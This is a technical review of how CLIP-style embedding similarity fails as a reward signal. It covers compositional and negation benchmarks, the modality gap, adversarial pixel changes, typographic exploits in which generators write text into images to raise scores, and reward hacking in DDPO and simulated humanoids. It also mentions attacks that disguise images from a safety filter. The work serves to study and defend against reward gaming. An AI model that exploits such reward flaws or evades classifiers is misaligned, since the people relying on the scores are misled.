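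Newer encoders do somewhat better overall. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) measured 79% on SugarCrepe for a small version of the original CLIP, 80% for MetaCLIP 2, and 84% for both DFN and SigLIP 2. But in more than a third of the examples, the wrong caption adds a phrase to the right one. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that the wrong caption in these examples is almost always longer, so choosing the shorter caption would get almost all of them right. On swaps alone, a large version of SigLIP scores 73% in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026).

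SugarCrepe changes only the caption, whereas a reward usually holds the text fixed and compares images. Delisle and Perona's benchmark changes both. They generated 80 realistic scenes and 1,776 edited copies, each with one detail altered, such as a tin that turns from red to blue. An edit changed 8% of the pixels on average, and CLIP's embeddings of the two images had an average cosine of 0.986. Comparing each image in a pair with each of the two captions gives four cosines. An encoder passes if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. All 22 encoders passed less often than that, and the best, a SigLIP 2 model, passed on 13.9% of pairs.

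When the edit gave one object a new colour, encoders passed 17 to 52% of the time. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of the time. These low pass rates don't establish that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, as Delisle and Perona conclude, because an encoder that scores the same caption higher for both images fails every time, even though half of its choices between captions are right. Their breakdown of What's Up, an older test with photographs of two objects in different positions, shows this pattern. CLIP chose the right caption 92% of the time when the correct position was "on" and 22% when it was "under". Across all positions, it was right on 51% of single choices but passed only about 1% of the sets of four.

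The most relevant test for a reward is whether a fixed caption scores higher with the right image than with the wrong one. On the What's Up benchmark, CLIP passed this test 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which includes multiple-choice questions with four captions per image. Each caption says that an object is present, that an object is absent, or that one object is present and another is absent. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the correct caption for 82% of the questions where that caption said an object was present, but for 3% of those where it said an object was absent, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

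We would expect an encoder that ignores "not" to score far below chance. For a photograph of a dog, the correct caption might be "This photo does not show a bicycle" and a wrong one "This photo does not show a dog". Without the "not", the wrong caption matches the picture better than the correct one.

Larger models did no better, and neither do newer ones. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 24 to 27% for three sizes of SigLIP 2 on the questions built from COCO photographs. Small differences between papers mean little here, since published scores for the original CLIP on these questions range from 16% in *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) to 39% in NegBench itself.

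NegBench also has a search task, with queries such as a beach with no people. Its labels count only one image per query as correct, even when several fit. Sammani and colleagues checked the results with a judge model instead, which rated 40% of CLIP's top-ranked images as fitting the whole query, compared with 24% under the labels. Of the top images that fitted the rest of the query, about 85% also lacked the unwanted object. That is weak evidence that CLIP understands negation because, as Kim and colleagues note, the unwanted object rarely appears alongside the wanted one in such collections.

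Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure. In their simplified model, every concept has its own perpendicular axis. Let α be the dog component of an image, which is zero when there is no dog and positive otherwise, and β the dog component of the caption "a cat without a dog". Adding a dog to a picture of a cat changes the score by

α × β

so the score falls only if β is negative. Training pulls the caption towards its matching images, all of which have α = 0, and that pull never makes β negative. At the optimum β is zero, and a dog makes no difference to the score.

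This covers only the half of the contrastive loss that pulls true pairs together. The other half pushes captions away from images that don't match them, and it could make β negative if those images often showed a cat with a dog. Kim and colleagues reply that such examples would mostly teach a general response to the word "without" that penalises every unmentioned object equally.

The proposed remedy adds a second score. It parses the sentence to find the negated object, estimates from the image embedding whether that object is present, and subtracts a penalty. With this change, the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from 24% to 81% on the COCO questions, so the image embeddings already held much of the needed information. A designer who wants to exclude something would do better to score it separately and subtract that score than to write "without" in the task description.

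### Words copied into pictures

The tests so far change a caption or an object, while *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) changes the text inside the pictures. It studies models that turn captions into scientific figures by writing programs in TikZ, a drawing language. One of its measures is CLIPScore, the similarity between the embeddings of the finished figure and the caption, computed with SigLIP.

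Most of the models that Belouadi and colleagues compare read the caption as words. TikZero instead converts the caption into vectors like those of an image and draws from these, which makes copying the wording harder. Its figures looked more like the originals than those of AutomaTikZ v2, a comparable model that reads the words, but its CLIPScore was lower. The researchers suspected that AutomaTikZ v2 was gaining points by copying phrases from the caption into the figure.

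To check, they applied the ROT13 cipher to all visible text in the generated figures, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "robot" becomes "ebobg". Then they recomputed the score. The more a figure's score came from matching words, the more it should fall.

| Model | Form in which it receives the caption | CLIPScore × 100 | After the cipher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
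| IDEFICS 3 | words | 14.3 | 4.9 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | words | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | words | 24.9 | 12.2 | 49% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | words | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero+ | both | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned | image-like vectors | 10.7 | 6.5 | 61% |
| TikZero, cosine loss | image-like vectors | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| TikZero, squared-error loss | image-like vectors | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |

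Except for the original AutomaTikZ, models that read the words kept 34 to 51% of their score, while the versions of TikZero that don't read them kept 61 to 78%. The original AutomaTikZ kept 75%, but it started from a score of only 4.0. AutomaTikZ v2's lead of more than five points over TikZero almost disappeared.

Human raters had also seen a smaller difference. On a scale from −1 to 1 for matching the caption, they gave AutomaTikZ v2 an average of −0.18 and TikZero −0.25. Belouadi and colleagues put this difference at 40% smaller than the gap in CLIPScore. GPT-4o's lead was more genuine, since the model stayed ahead after the cipher and people rated it highest, at 0.40.

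Some of the drop in score was justified, because a diagram needs labels and gibberish labels make it a worse match for its caption. Even the human-made figures in the test set kept only 50.8% of their score, so losing about half is normal for a good figure. The percentages also depend on the scale's zero point, which contrastive training doesn't determine, as the previous section showed. The change in ranking doesn't depend on the zero point. Two models with very different scores scored nearly the same once neither could gain by matching words.

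### Text embeddings in a narrow cone

Comparing two texts avoids the problem of comparing words with pictures, but it has other difficulties, including anisotropy, which means that the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others and often crowd into a narrow cone. Suppose every text's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 perpendicular to it. Two texts with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, and two with opposite individual parts have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, so the order is right but all the scores are close to 1.

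*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One of its 768 dimensions accounted for 41% of the variance. This is worse than a shared offset because a dimension that varies so much can also rank pairs in the wrong order.

Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other simple similarity formulas on 19 encoders and seven datasets, and proposed checking the share of total variance in the largest dimension. The best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.001 in the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, and by 0.055 in the nine where it was above 1%. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from those nine encoders raised cosine's correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had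 little effect on the alternatives' advantage.

Most encoders trained for similarity pass the check, and most raw language models fail it. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective and still fails, so it is better to run the check than to assume the result. Passing means only that no other simple formula does much better. On the encoders that passed, cosine's average correlation with the labels was 0.60, which leaves plenty of room for scores that are too high or too low.

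Some cosine scores are too low because the words being compared are common. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used vectors from the language model BERT to compare uses of the same word in two sentences in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. For the most common tenth of words, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed a cosine threshold tuned on other examples.

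Similarity scores can be too high when a small change alters or reverses the meaning of a sentence. Delisle and Perona computed the similarity of their paired captions with MPNet, a sentence encoder whose family passes Parupudi's check. The captions in each pair differ in one detail, which in some pairs is whether an object is present. The average cosine was 0.85 for pairs of short captions, 0.92 for medium ones and 0.97 for long ones. One wrong detail lowers the score less in a longer text, which matters for anyone who plans to reward a model for matching a reference answer.

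Similarity scores are also unreliable when words are reordered within a sentence. SugarCrepe++, a follow-up to SugarCrepe, tests whether a text encoder places two differently worded captions with the same meaning closer to each other than to a third caption with swapped words. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports that the large SigLIP model's text encoder did so for 42% of the swaps, so shared wording often outweighed shared meaning even in this text-only comparison.

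### The gap between images and texts

*Mind the Gap* (2022) traced the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings, to initialisation. It found that two randomly initialised networks already produce embeddings in two separate narrow cones, and that contrastive training preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that a gap remained even in an idealised set-up without those causes, and attributed it to the contrastive loss itself. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measured the gap in newer encoders as well, including SigLIP 2.

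The modality gap makes absolute scores hard to interpret. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) explains that true pairs score higher than false ones, which is enough for search, but the true pairs' cosine similarity stays far from 1. When Kim and colleagues searched with SigLIP 2 for a car without a traffic light, the top five images scored about 0.15, and all five contained a traffic light. A designer can't tell from a score of 0.15 alone whether an image is a near-perfect match or a failure. One answer is to fit the scores to human ratings first, as *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does.

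The gap can also affect which image wins. Write v for an image embedding, t for a text embedding, and μᵥ and μₜ for the averages over many images and texts. Then

v · t = v · μₜ + (v − μᵥ) · (t − μₜ) + μᵥ · (t − μₜ)

The last term is the same for every image, so it can't change which image scores highest. The middle term compares what is distinctive about the image with what is distinctive about the text. The first term depends only on the image and is larger for images closer to the average caption, whatever the task, so an image can score higher without matching the task any better.

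Subtracting the two averages from the embeddings before comparing them leaves only the middle term. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that this improves results in collections that mix images and texts. The difference direction from the first section also cancels the image-only term, because the task text and the baseline both contain μₜ. But a smaller gap isn't always better. *Mind the Gap* found that widening it sometimes improved CLIP's classification.

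### Which errors an optimiser could use

The false positives in these tests differ in how much they raise the score. Swapped colours, as noted in the previous section, barely change CLIP's cosine, so an optimiser might settle on the wrong arrangement by accident. Copied words raise the score far more. The cipher removed 18 of the 32 points that GPT-4o's figures had scored, while only 6 points separated GPT-4o from the cosine version of TikZero afterwards. An image generator that can write text can easily raise its score this way, but a simulated robot in a room without text can't.

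Tests on fixed data can show that a false positive exists, but whether an optimiser finds it depends on what the optimiser can change and how hard it searches. The optimiser may also find false positives that no test collection contains. SigLIP 2's 84% on SugarCrepe is an average over ordinary photographs with captions written by people and ChatGPT, whereas an optimiser searches for the single input with the highest score.

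## Images and image generators optimised to match a text embedding

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to find an image with a high CLIP score. It starts with any picture, computes how the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. If the text vector for "a photo of a cat" represents cats, the picture should gradually turn into a cat.

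Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) found in *FuseDream* that raising an image's CLIP score for a text often doesn't make the image match the text better. They made tiny changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph that greatly raised its score for the target text but left it looking almost identical. They also searched the outputs of BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic picture. Starting from a code that produced a dog, they adjusted it to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

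### How pixel changes raise the score

A typical CLIP model takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the score changes as number i increases. The attack that Liu and colleagues used on the photograph moves every number by the same small amount ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. To a first approximation, the score rises by

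ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₁₅₀₅₂₈|)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every |gᵢ| is 0.0001 (an invented figure), and ε is 4/255, a change most people wouldn't notice. The score then rises by about 0.24, which would roughly double a typical CLIP score, because the small effects of all 150,528 pixel values add up.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each number moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.0006, which is 388 times less. A score can therefore work well on noisy photographs and still fail badly once someone searches for its weaknesses. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes this point about image classifiers in general.

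Compression adds to the problem, because the smaller CLIP models reduce an image's 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers. To a first approximation, there are at least 150,016 independent ways to change any image slightly without changing its embedding. A huge variety of images must therefore have nearly the same embedding, and most of them don't look like anything recognisable.

A slightly wrong text vector would not cause this failure. The earlier derivation of the effect of a wrong angle assumed that an image's embedding determines how much of the concept the image contains. That assumption fails here, because two nearly identical pictures of a dog can have very different cosine similarities with "cat".

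### Global and directional losses

Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, retrained a whole generator instead of adjusting one image. They wanted, for example, to turn a generator of dogs into a generator of cats without showing it a single picture of a cat. The obvious loss, which they call global, is

L_global = 1 − cos(E_I(G(w)), E_T(t_target))

where G(w) is the image that generator G makes from latent code w, and E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising a CLIP reward.

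The global loss failed to produce meaningful images in any domain that Gal and colleagues tried, for two reasons. Training could now change the generator's weights, so nothing kept the images realistic, and the generator learned to add pixel patterns that raised the score. The loss also does not reward variety. If one picture scores best for "Cat", the loss is lowest when the generator makes that picture from every latent code, which is called mode collapse.

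Their alternative, the directional CLIP loss, keeps a frozen copy of the original generator and compares the two copies' outputs from the same latent code:

ΔT = E_T(t_target) − E_T(t_source)

ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))

L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

If the source text is "Dog" and the target text is "Cat", each new image should differ from its original along the direction from "Dog" to "Cat".

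An invented example shows why this discourages collapse. Suppose that ΔT points along (1, 0) and that the frozen generator makes two images of dogs with the embeddings (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). (For simplicity, these vectors don't have length 1.) If training moves both embeddings to (1, 0), the changes are (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). Each has a cosine of 0.89 with ΔT, so the loss is 0.11. If training instead shifts both embeddings by (1, 0), they stay apart and the loss is zero.

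Fooling CLIP with pixel changes also becomes harder, because the generator would have to do it on an unlimited number of different images. The global loss also covers every latent code, but the generator can collapse to one well-tuned image and produce it for all of them.

Gal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the generated images in two dimensions. Under the global loss, the images drifted away from the real cats and eventually clustered in one spot. Under the directional loss, they moved from the dogs towards the cats and stayed more spread out. Yet the retrained generator still made a mixture of cats, dogs and animals in between, so the team had to add another network that steers latent codes towards the cats. The mixture may be because the cosine in the directional loss ignores the length of ΔI, so a small step towards "cat" satisfies the loss as well as a complete transformation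 does.

Alanov, Titov and Vetrov (2022), in *HyperDomainNet*, argue that the directional loss only postpones collapse. In their experiments, the generator's outputs stayed varied early in training but began to collapse after several hundred iterations, and some targets needed many more iterations to look acceptable. They attribute the collapse to the loss's use of cosine to compare differences between CLIP embeddings. Cosine is a natural measure of distance on the sphere where the embeddings lie, but the differences don't lie on that sphere.

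This explanation isn't very convincing, since the angle between two differences is still well defined. The example above suggests a simpler one. If the two dogs start at ±0.2 instead of ±0.5, the loss from merging them falls from 0.11 to 0.02. Pictures from a single domain probably have similar embeddings, so making them all the same adds little to the generator's loss.

Alanov and colleagues propose an extra loss that compares images in pairs:

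Σᵢⱼ ( E_I(G_frozen(wᵢ)) · E_I(G_frozen(wⱼ)) − E_I(G_train(wᵢ)) · E_I(G_train(wⱼ)) )²

The loss is meant to keep two dissimilar images equally dissimilar after training. The team tested it on a related task, in which a face generator learns to make sketches from one example sketch instead of a text. Adding the loss to an existing method improved FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images on which lower is better, from 78.4 to 71.5. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real sketches, rose from 0.33 to 0.50. But recall, the share of the real sketches' variety that the generator covers, fell from 0.017 to 0.014. In a version with far fewer trainable parameters, recall rose from 0.017 to 0.028. These results are odd for a loss meant to prevent collapse, because the sketches became more realistic but coverage was close to zero with or without it.

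### Averaging the score over altered copies

For single images, Liu and colleagues changed the score itself. Their AugCLIP score is the average CLIP score over randomly altered copies of the image:

s_AugCLIP(T, I) = E[ s_CLIP(T, I′) ]

Here T is the text, and I′ is a copy of image I with random changes to its colour, position or size, or with a piece cut out. A pattern of pixels tuned to one exact image tends to stop working when the image shifts, whereas a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the cat moves slightly to the left.

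Maximising this average from the same dog image soon produced a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both experiments, so no one could have told from that score alone which one had produced a cat.

The averaged score also misses some flaws. For the prompt "An elephant on top of a roof", Liu and colleagues pasted one generated picture onto another. A version with a clear break between the two pictures scored about as well as one where they blended together, so the team added a separate penalty for the mismatch.

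### Optimising at several resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures out of ordinary CLIP models mainly by changing how they represented the image during the search. They write it as a sum of grids of different sizes, from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Pᵣ is a grid of r × r coloured cells. The resize function stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values in range. Gradient ascent adjusts all the grids at once.

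Each cell of the 8 × 8 grid controls a patch of roughly 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients across the patch, in which noise-like contributions mostly cancel and those from broad areas of colour add up. The search therefore makes faster progress on large shapes than it would pixel by pixel. The grids change which high-scoring images the search tends to find, but the finest grid can still represent any picture, including every noise pattern that scores highly.

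Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Adding random shifts, random noise and an average over three CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the grids gave a natural-looking picture. They show examples but don't report success rates, and they mention that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason.

They also had to correct the target. To stop CLIP's score from favouring pictures that spell out the prompt, they subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", or 0.6 times in some examples. Subtracting the similarity to "multiple exposure" prevented images stacked on top of one another. So the copied words that the cipher test exposed in finished figures also attract an optimiser that controls every pixel. For embeddings of length 1, a weighted sum of cosines is the same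 as a dot product with one combined vector:

Σₖ wₖ (s · uₖ) = s · (Σₖ wₖ uₖ)

where s is the image's embedding, uₖ the embedding of phrase k and wₖ its weight. Each correction therefore turns the target towards or away from another phrase. The good pictures came from a direction that Fort and Whitaker had adjusted by hand, and the embedding of the caption alone was not enough.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of search on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that also accepts images, and counted how often it succeeded. Their target was a concept direction inside the model, computed as the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" minus the average activation for 100 other words. They optimised an image until its activations at the same layer pointed in a similar direction, then asked GPT-5 what the image showed.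 GPT-5 played no part in the optimisation, so its answers are a good test of whether the search found the concept or a quirk of Gemma.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. But it had been told the category, and random guessing among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the failures are hard to interpret, because the search may have gone wrong even where the direction was fine.

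### Making the encoder harder to fool

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, worked on the image encoder instead. One of their training methods starts from the ordinary encoder φ_orig and adjusts a copy, φ, to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

For each photograph x, the training procedure searches for the most damaging change δ that moves no pixel value by more than 4/255. It then adjusts the image encoder so that the altered photograph gets nearly the same embedding the original had before training. The text encoder does not change.

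Croce and colleagues then ran plain gradient ascent from a noisy grey image towards a text embedding, without grids or random shifts. The ordinary CLIP encoder produced mostly noise. The robust encoder produced images with recognisable features of the prompt, including famous paintings and public figures. Optimising several altered copies at once sometimes produced meaningful images with ordinary CLIP too, but the robust encoder's images were clearly better.

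These comparisons are again by eye, but the team also measured how well the encoders rate similarity between images. The table compares two encoders of the same design, before and after robust training.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with people about which of two images is closer to a third (NIGHTS) | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| The same test under attack | 0.0% | 74.3% |
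| The same kind of judgement on small, distorted image patches (BAPPS) | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| The same test under attack | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Detecting pornographic images | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| The same test when an attacker disguises the images | 4.2% | 75.0% |

The robust encoder was also slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs, although robustness often reduces accuracy there. However, it became less accurate at naming the objects in ordinary photographs, and large enough changes to its inputs still reduced its accuracy on the similarity tests to zero.

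Fort and Lakshminarayanan built robustness into an image classifier in a different way. Their classifier sees several resolutions of each image at once and combines predictions from several of its layers. An attack that makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car usually leaves the features in earlier layers looking like a dog. The classifier combines the predictions by taking, for example, the third-highest for each category instead of the average, so one fooled layer can't decide the result. It kept about 72% accuracy on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset under a standard set of attacks, a figure that stronger attacks could only lower. Other researchers have since designed attacks specifically for this defence, though Fort has disputed how they implemented them. Gradient ascent against the classifier produced interpretable pictures.

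### Was the direction right all along?

Croce and colleagues kept the target text embedding the same and changed only the image encoder, and the result went from noise to recognisable content. The experiment comes close to isolating the cause of the noise, which was mainly the image encoder. Fort and Whitaker's pictures support this conclusion because they show that ordinary CLIP also gives high scores to sensible images, though the search tends to miss them.

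That doesn't make the direction a safe objective. A recognisable picture shows that some high-scoring images fit the prompt, but a designer needs any image the optimiser reaches to fit it. Robust training only covers changes of up to 4/255 to photographs, and a search that starts from grey changes the image by much more.

Robust training also preserves CLIP's associations with words. It keeps the embeddings of ordinary photographs close to their original values and doesn't change the text embeddings, so if CLIP's score links nurses with women, the robust version's score probably will too. Croce and colleagues also got more realistic images when they optimised towards the embedding of a real photograph rather than a text. They suspect the modality gap is the cause. If so, text embeddings are awkward targets even for a robust encoder.

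### Associations that inversion brought out

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used gradient ascent as a tool for finding out what CLIP associates with a prompt. They call this inversion. For a prompt p, they solve

max over x of cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + Reg(x)

where V and T are the image and text encoders, A makes random changes to colour and position and sometimes adds noise, and Reg discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The search starts at 64 × 64 pixels and moves up to 128 and then 224 over 3,400 steps.

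A second CLIP model sorted 100 images generated for the prompt "A successful student in university" into men and women, and labelled 98 as men. It labelled all 100 images as women for each of the prompts about a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife. For the prompts about a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic, it labelled between 97 and 99 images as men.

CLIP seems to default to men, except in caring jobs, rather than to link men with success. "A person with a high-paying job" gave 96 men, but "A person with a low-paying job" gave 97 and a prompt about a thief gave 96. The second CLIP model may have the same bias and classify ambiguous figures as men, although when the prompt specified a gender, its classification matched for at least 98 of every 100 images.

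These associations carry over to trained generators. When Gal and colleagues retrained a face generator with the text "doctor", it produced mostly men, and retraining with "nurse" produced mostly women.

Kazemi and colleagues also ran a safety filter over images made from the names of celebrities. With OpenAI's CLIP, the filter flagged an average of 66 images in 100 as sexual or otherwise unsafe for the five women and 14 in 100 for the four men. Models of the same design averaged 17 for the women and 11 for the men when trained on LAION-2B, and 37 and 11 when trained on the smaller LAION-400M. One actress's name led to 94 flagged images with OpenAI's model, and many sexual words lay close to her name in embedding space. Because this association is in the text embedding, the images would be optimised towards the wrong target even with a perfect image encoder.

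The prompt "A beautiful landscape" also led to flagged images in three attempts from different starting points, but apparently for another reason. The 20 words closest to the prompt's embedding were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while the words closest to the finished image's embedding were mostly obscene insults. So the target looks fine, and the search ended at an image with unwanted associations. This evidence is weaker, because the modality gap can make the words nearest to any image look strange. Running the same word search on ordinary landscape photographs would help show whether that happened here.

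Inversion can also get relationships backwards. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. This is one example, but we would expect such errors from a score that barely changes when two objects swap attributes.

Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not show these associations in normal uses such as classifying photographs. However, a designer who optimises against CLIP is doing something close to inversion. It would be sensible to invert a text embedding a hundred times and look at the pictures before using it as an objective.

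### Reinforcement learning on a generator

Gradient ascent needs to know how the score responds to every pixel. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO that needs only the score. It trains a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. DDPO treats each step as an action and scores the finished picture. In its simplest form, it changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

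E[ Σₜ ∇θ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

where c is the prompt, xₜ is the picture with t steps still to go, and r is the reward for the finished picture x₀. Steps that led to well-rewarded pictures become more likely. Since the method never sees the gradient of the reward, it can't work out a pixel attack directly. It can only reinforce things that the generator already does now and then, so its exploits tend to be visible.

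One of the rewards was a direction in CLIP's embedding space, taken from an aesthetics predictor. The predictor was a linear function of the image embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Training on this reward turned realistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. The predictor reflected the ratings, since the highest-rated images were mostly artworks, but someone who asked for a beautiful photograph of a horse would have got a drawing.

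Another reward measured whether the picture matched the prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described the picture, and a measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt:

reward = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the vectors for the prompt's tokens, and each dⱼ is the vector for a token of the description. The score uses each prompt token's closest match in the description.

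This worked fairly well for prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities. The original generator had never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved after training on all the prompts together, and the improvement extended to new animals and new activities. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities are usually drawn and rarely photographed, or that simple cartoons are easier for LLaVA to describe, in which case part of the improvement came from adapting the pictures to LLaVA.

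The reward failed on counting. For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the number above a picture with the wrong number of animals. LLaVA includes the written number in its description, which then matches the prompt. The writing takes up only a small part of the picture, while getting the count right means rearranging all of it.

This is a typographic exploit, like the spelled-out prompts that Fort and Whitaker had to suppress, but the reward here compares two texts instead of taking the cosine between an image and a text. Adding a captioning model didn't remove the weakness, because a model that can read text in an image can be misled by it. A designer could blur or mask any text before passing the image to the model, but the reward would then work poorly for prompts that legitimately ask for a sign or a label.

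### Higher scores without the requested edit

Image editing creates another incentive to game the objective, because the result is supposed to stay close to the original. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *FASTER* that an image–text score can rise even when the requested edit hasn't happened.

FASTER is an editing method that trains a small network for each picture. Its ideal distribution of outputs y, given a source picture s, is

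π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · exp( −α ‖y − s‖²/2 + β r(y) )

where p(y) is the probability of y under a pretrained image generator, r is the reward, and α, β and γ are weights. The formula favours plausible pictures that resemble the source and have a high reward. Suppose, however, that the request is to add a hat to a portrait and that r is a CLIP reward. None of the three terms requires a hat. The resemblance term may even favour a failed edit, since a hat covers part of the picture, and a subtle change that raises the score can leave the portrait almost as it was. The near-identical photographs in *FuseDream* showed that such changes exist.

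Zhou and colleagues therefore add a reward that doesn't depend on CLIP's image–text score. They add a lot of noise to the candidate picture and compare its probability under two descriptions, one of the requested result and one of the source:

E_edit(y) = E[ log p(yₜ | target text) − log p(yₜ | source text) ]

where yₜ is the noisy version of y. This is a difference between two texts, like the directional CLIP loss, but a generator's own predictions supply it. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so large features such as a hat should count for more than a delicate pattern of pixels.

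In comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3, with 300 edits for each of four tasks, FASTER had the best result on all four scores that the methods were optimising. This is weak evidence of good edits because, as Zhou and colleagues say, a higher reward alone doesn't establish that an edit succeeded. The additional validation metrics are better evidence, and FASTER led on several of those but not all.

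## Simulated agents trained on CLIP rewards

A simulated robot changes its camera image only by moving, so it can't produce most of the noise that raised CLIP scores in searches over pixels. It can still find poses and half-finished actions that look enough like the goal to score well.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid on eight poses, including kneeling. They described each pose in one sentence and used plain cosine similarity as the only reward. Each run lasted 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

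The robot succeeded 100% of the time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the robot's feet are round. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the team suspects that CLIP can't detect such small differences. Rewording the descriptions and adjusting the training settings didn't help much.

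One author rated every episode, watching 100 per pose and counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. A second rater might have changed the 64% figure, but probably not the difference between 100% and 0%.

For each pose, the team ran training four times and evaluated the saved version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward. This hides any runs that failed to learn, so the 100% figures don't measure how reliably training works. But it is a fairly tough check for reward hacking, because the version with the highest reward is most likely to have exploited an error in the reward. For five poses, that version had learned the intended pose.

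The robot's success at kneeling depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original graphics, it knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

The same thing happened in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill. Training failed with the default, very abstract drawing because the CLIP reward, though highest in roughly the right place, rose too unevenly. The car succeeded every time with a textured mountain and a modified reward.

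In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, Rocamonde and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. Under that rule, an agent collects more reward by balancing for longer, so any positive reward would teach it to balance. CLIP could then have looked like a good reward even if its scores were unrelated to how well the pole was balanced.

### The regularised reward

The modified reward is the regularised CLIP reward mentioned in the first section. With s, g and b again standing for the embeddings of the camera image, the task text and the baseline text, it is

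R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α is a strength between 0 and 1. If x is the distance along the line from proj(s) to g, and y is the distance from s to the line, the formula becomes

R = 1 − ½ [x² + (1 − α)² y²]

At α = 0, this equals the plain cosine. At α = 0.5, the squared distance from the line counts a quarter as much, and at α = 1 it doesn't count at all.

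This reward peaks at g, whereas a projection onto g − b keeps rising beyond it. In the worked example in the first section, a picture of something kneeling with no robot in view had by far the highest projection. With α = 1, the regularised reward gives that picture 0.80, the same as a standing robot, and gives the kneeling robot 0.998. The kneeling robot now ranks above the picture without a robot, but any picture that projects to g on the line still gets full reward, whatever else it shows. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend intermediate values of α because the line may not capture everything relevant to the task.

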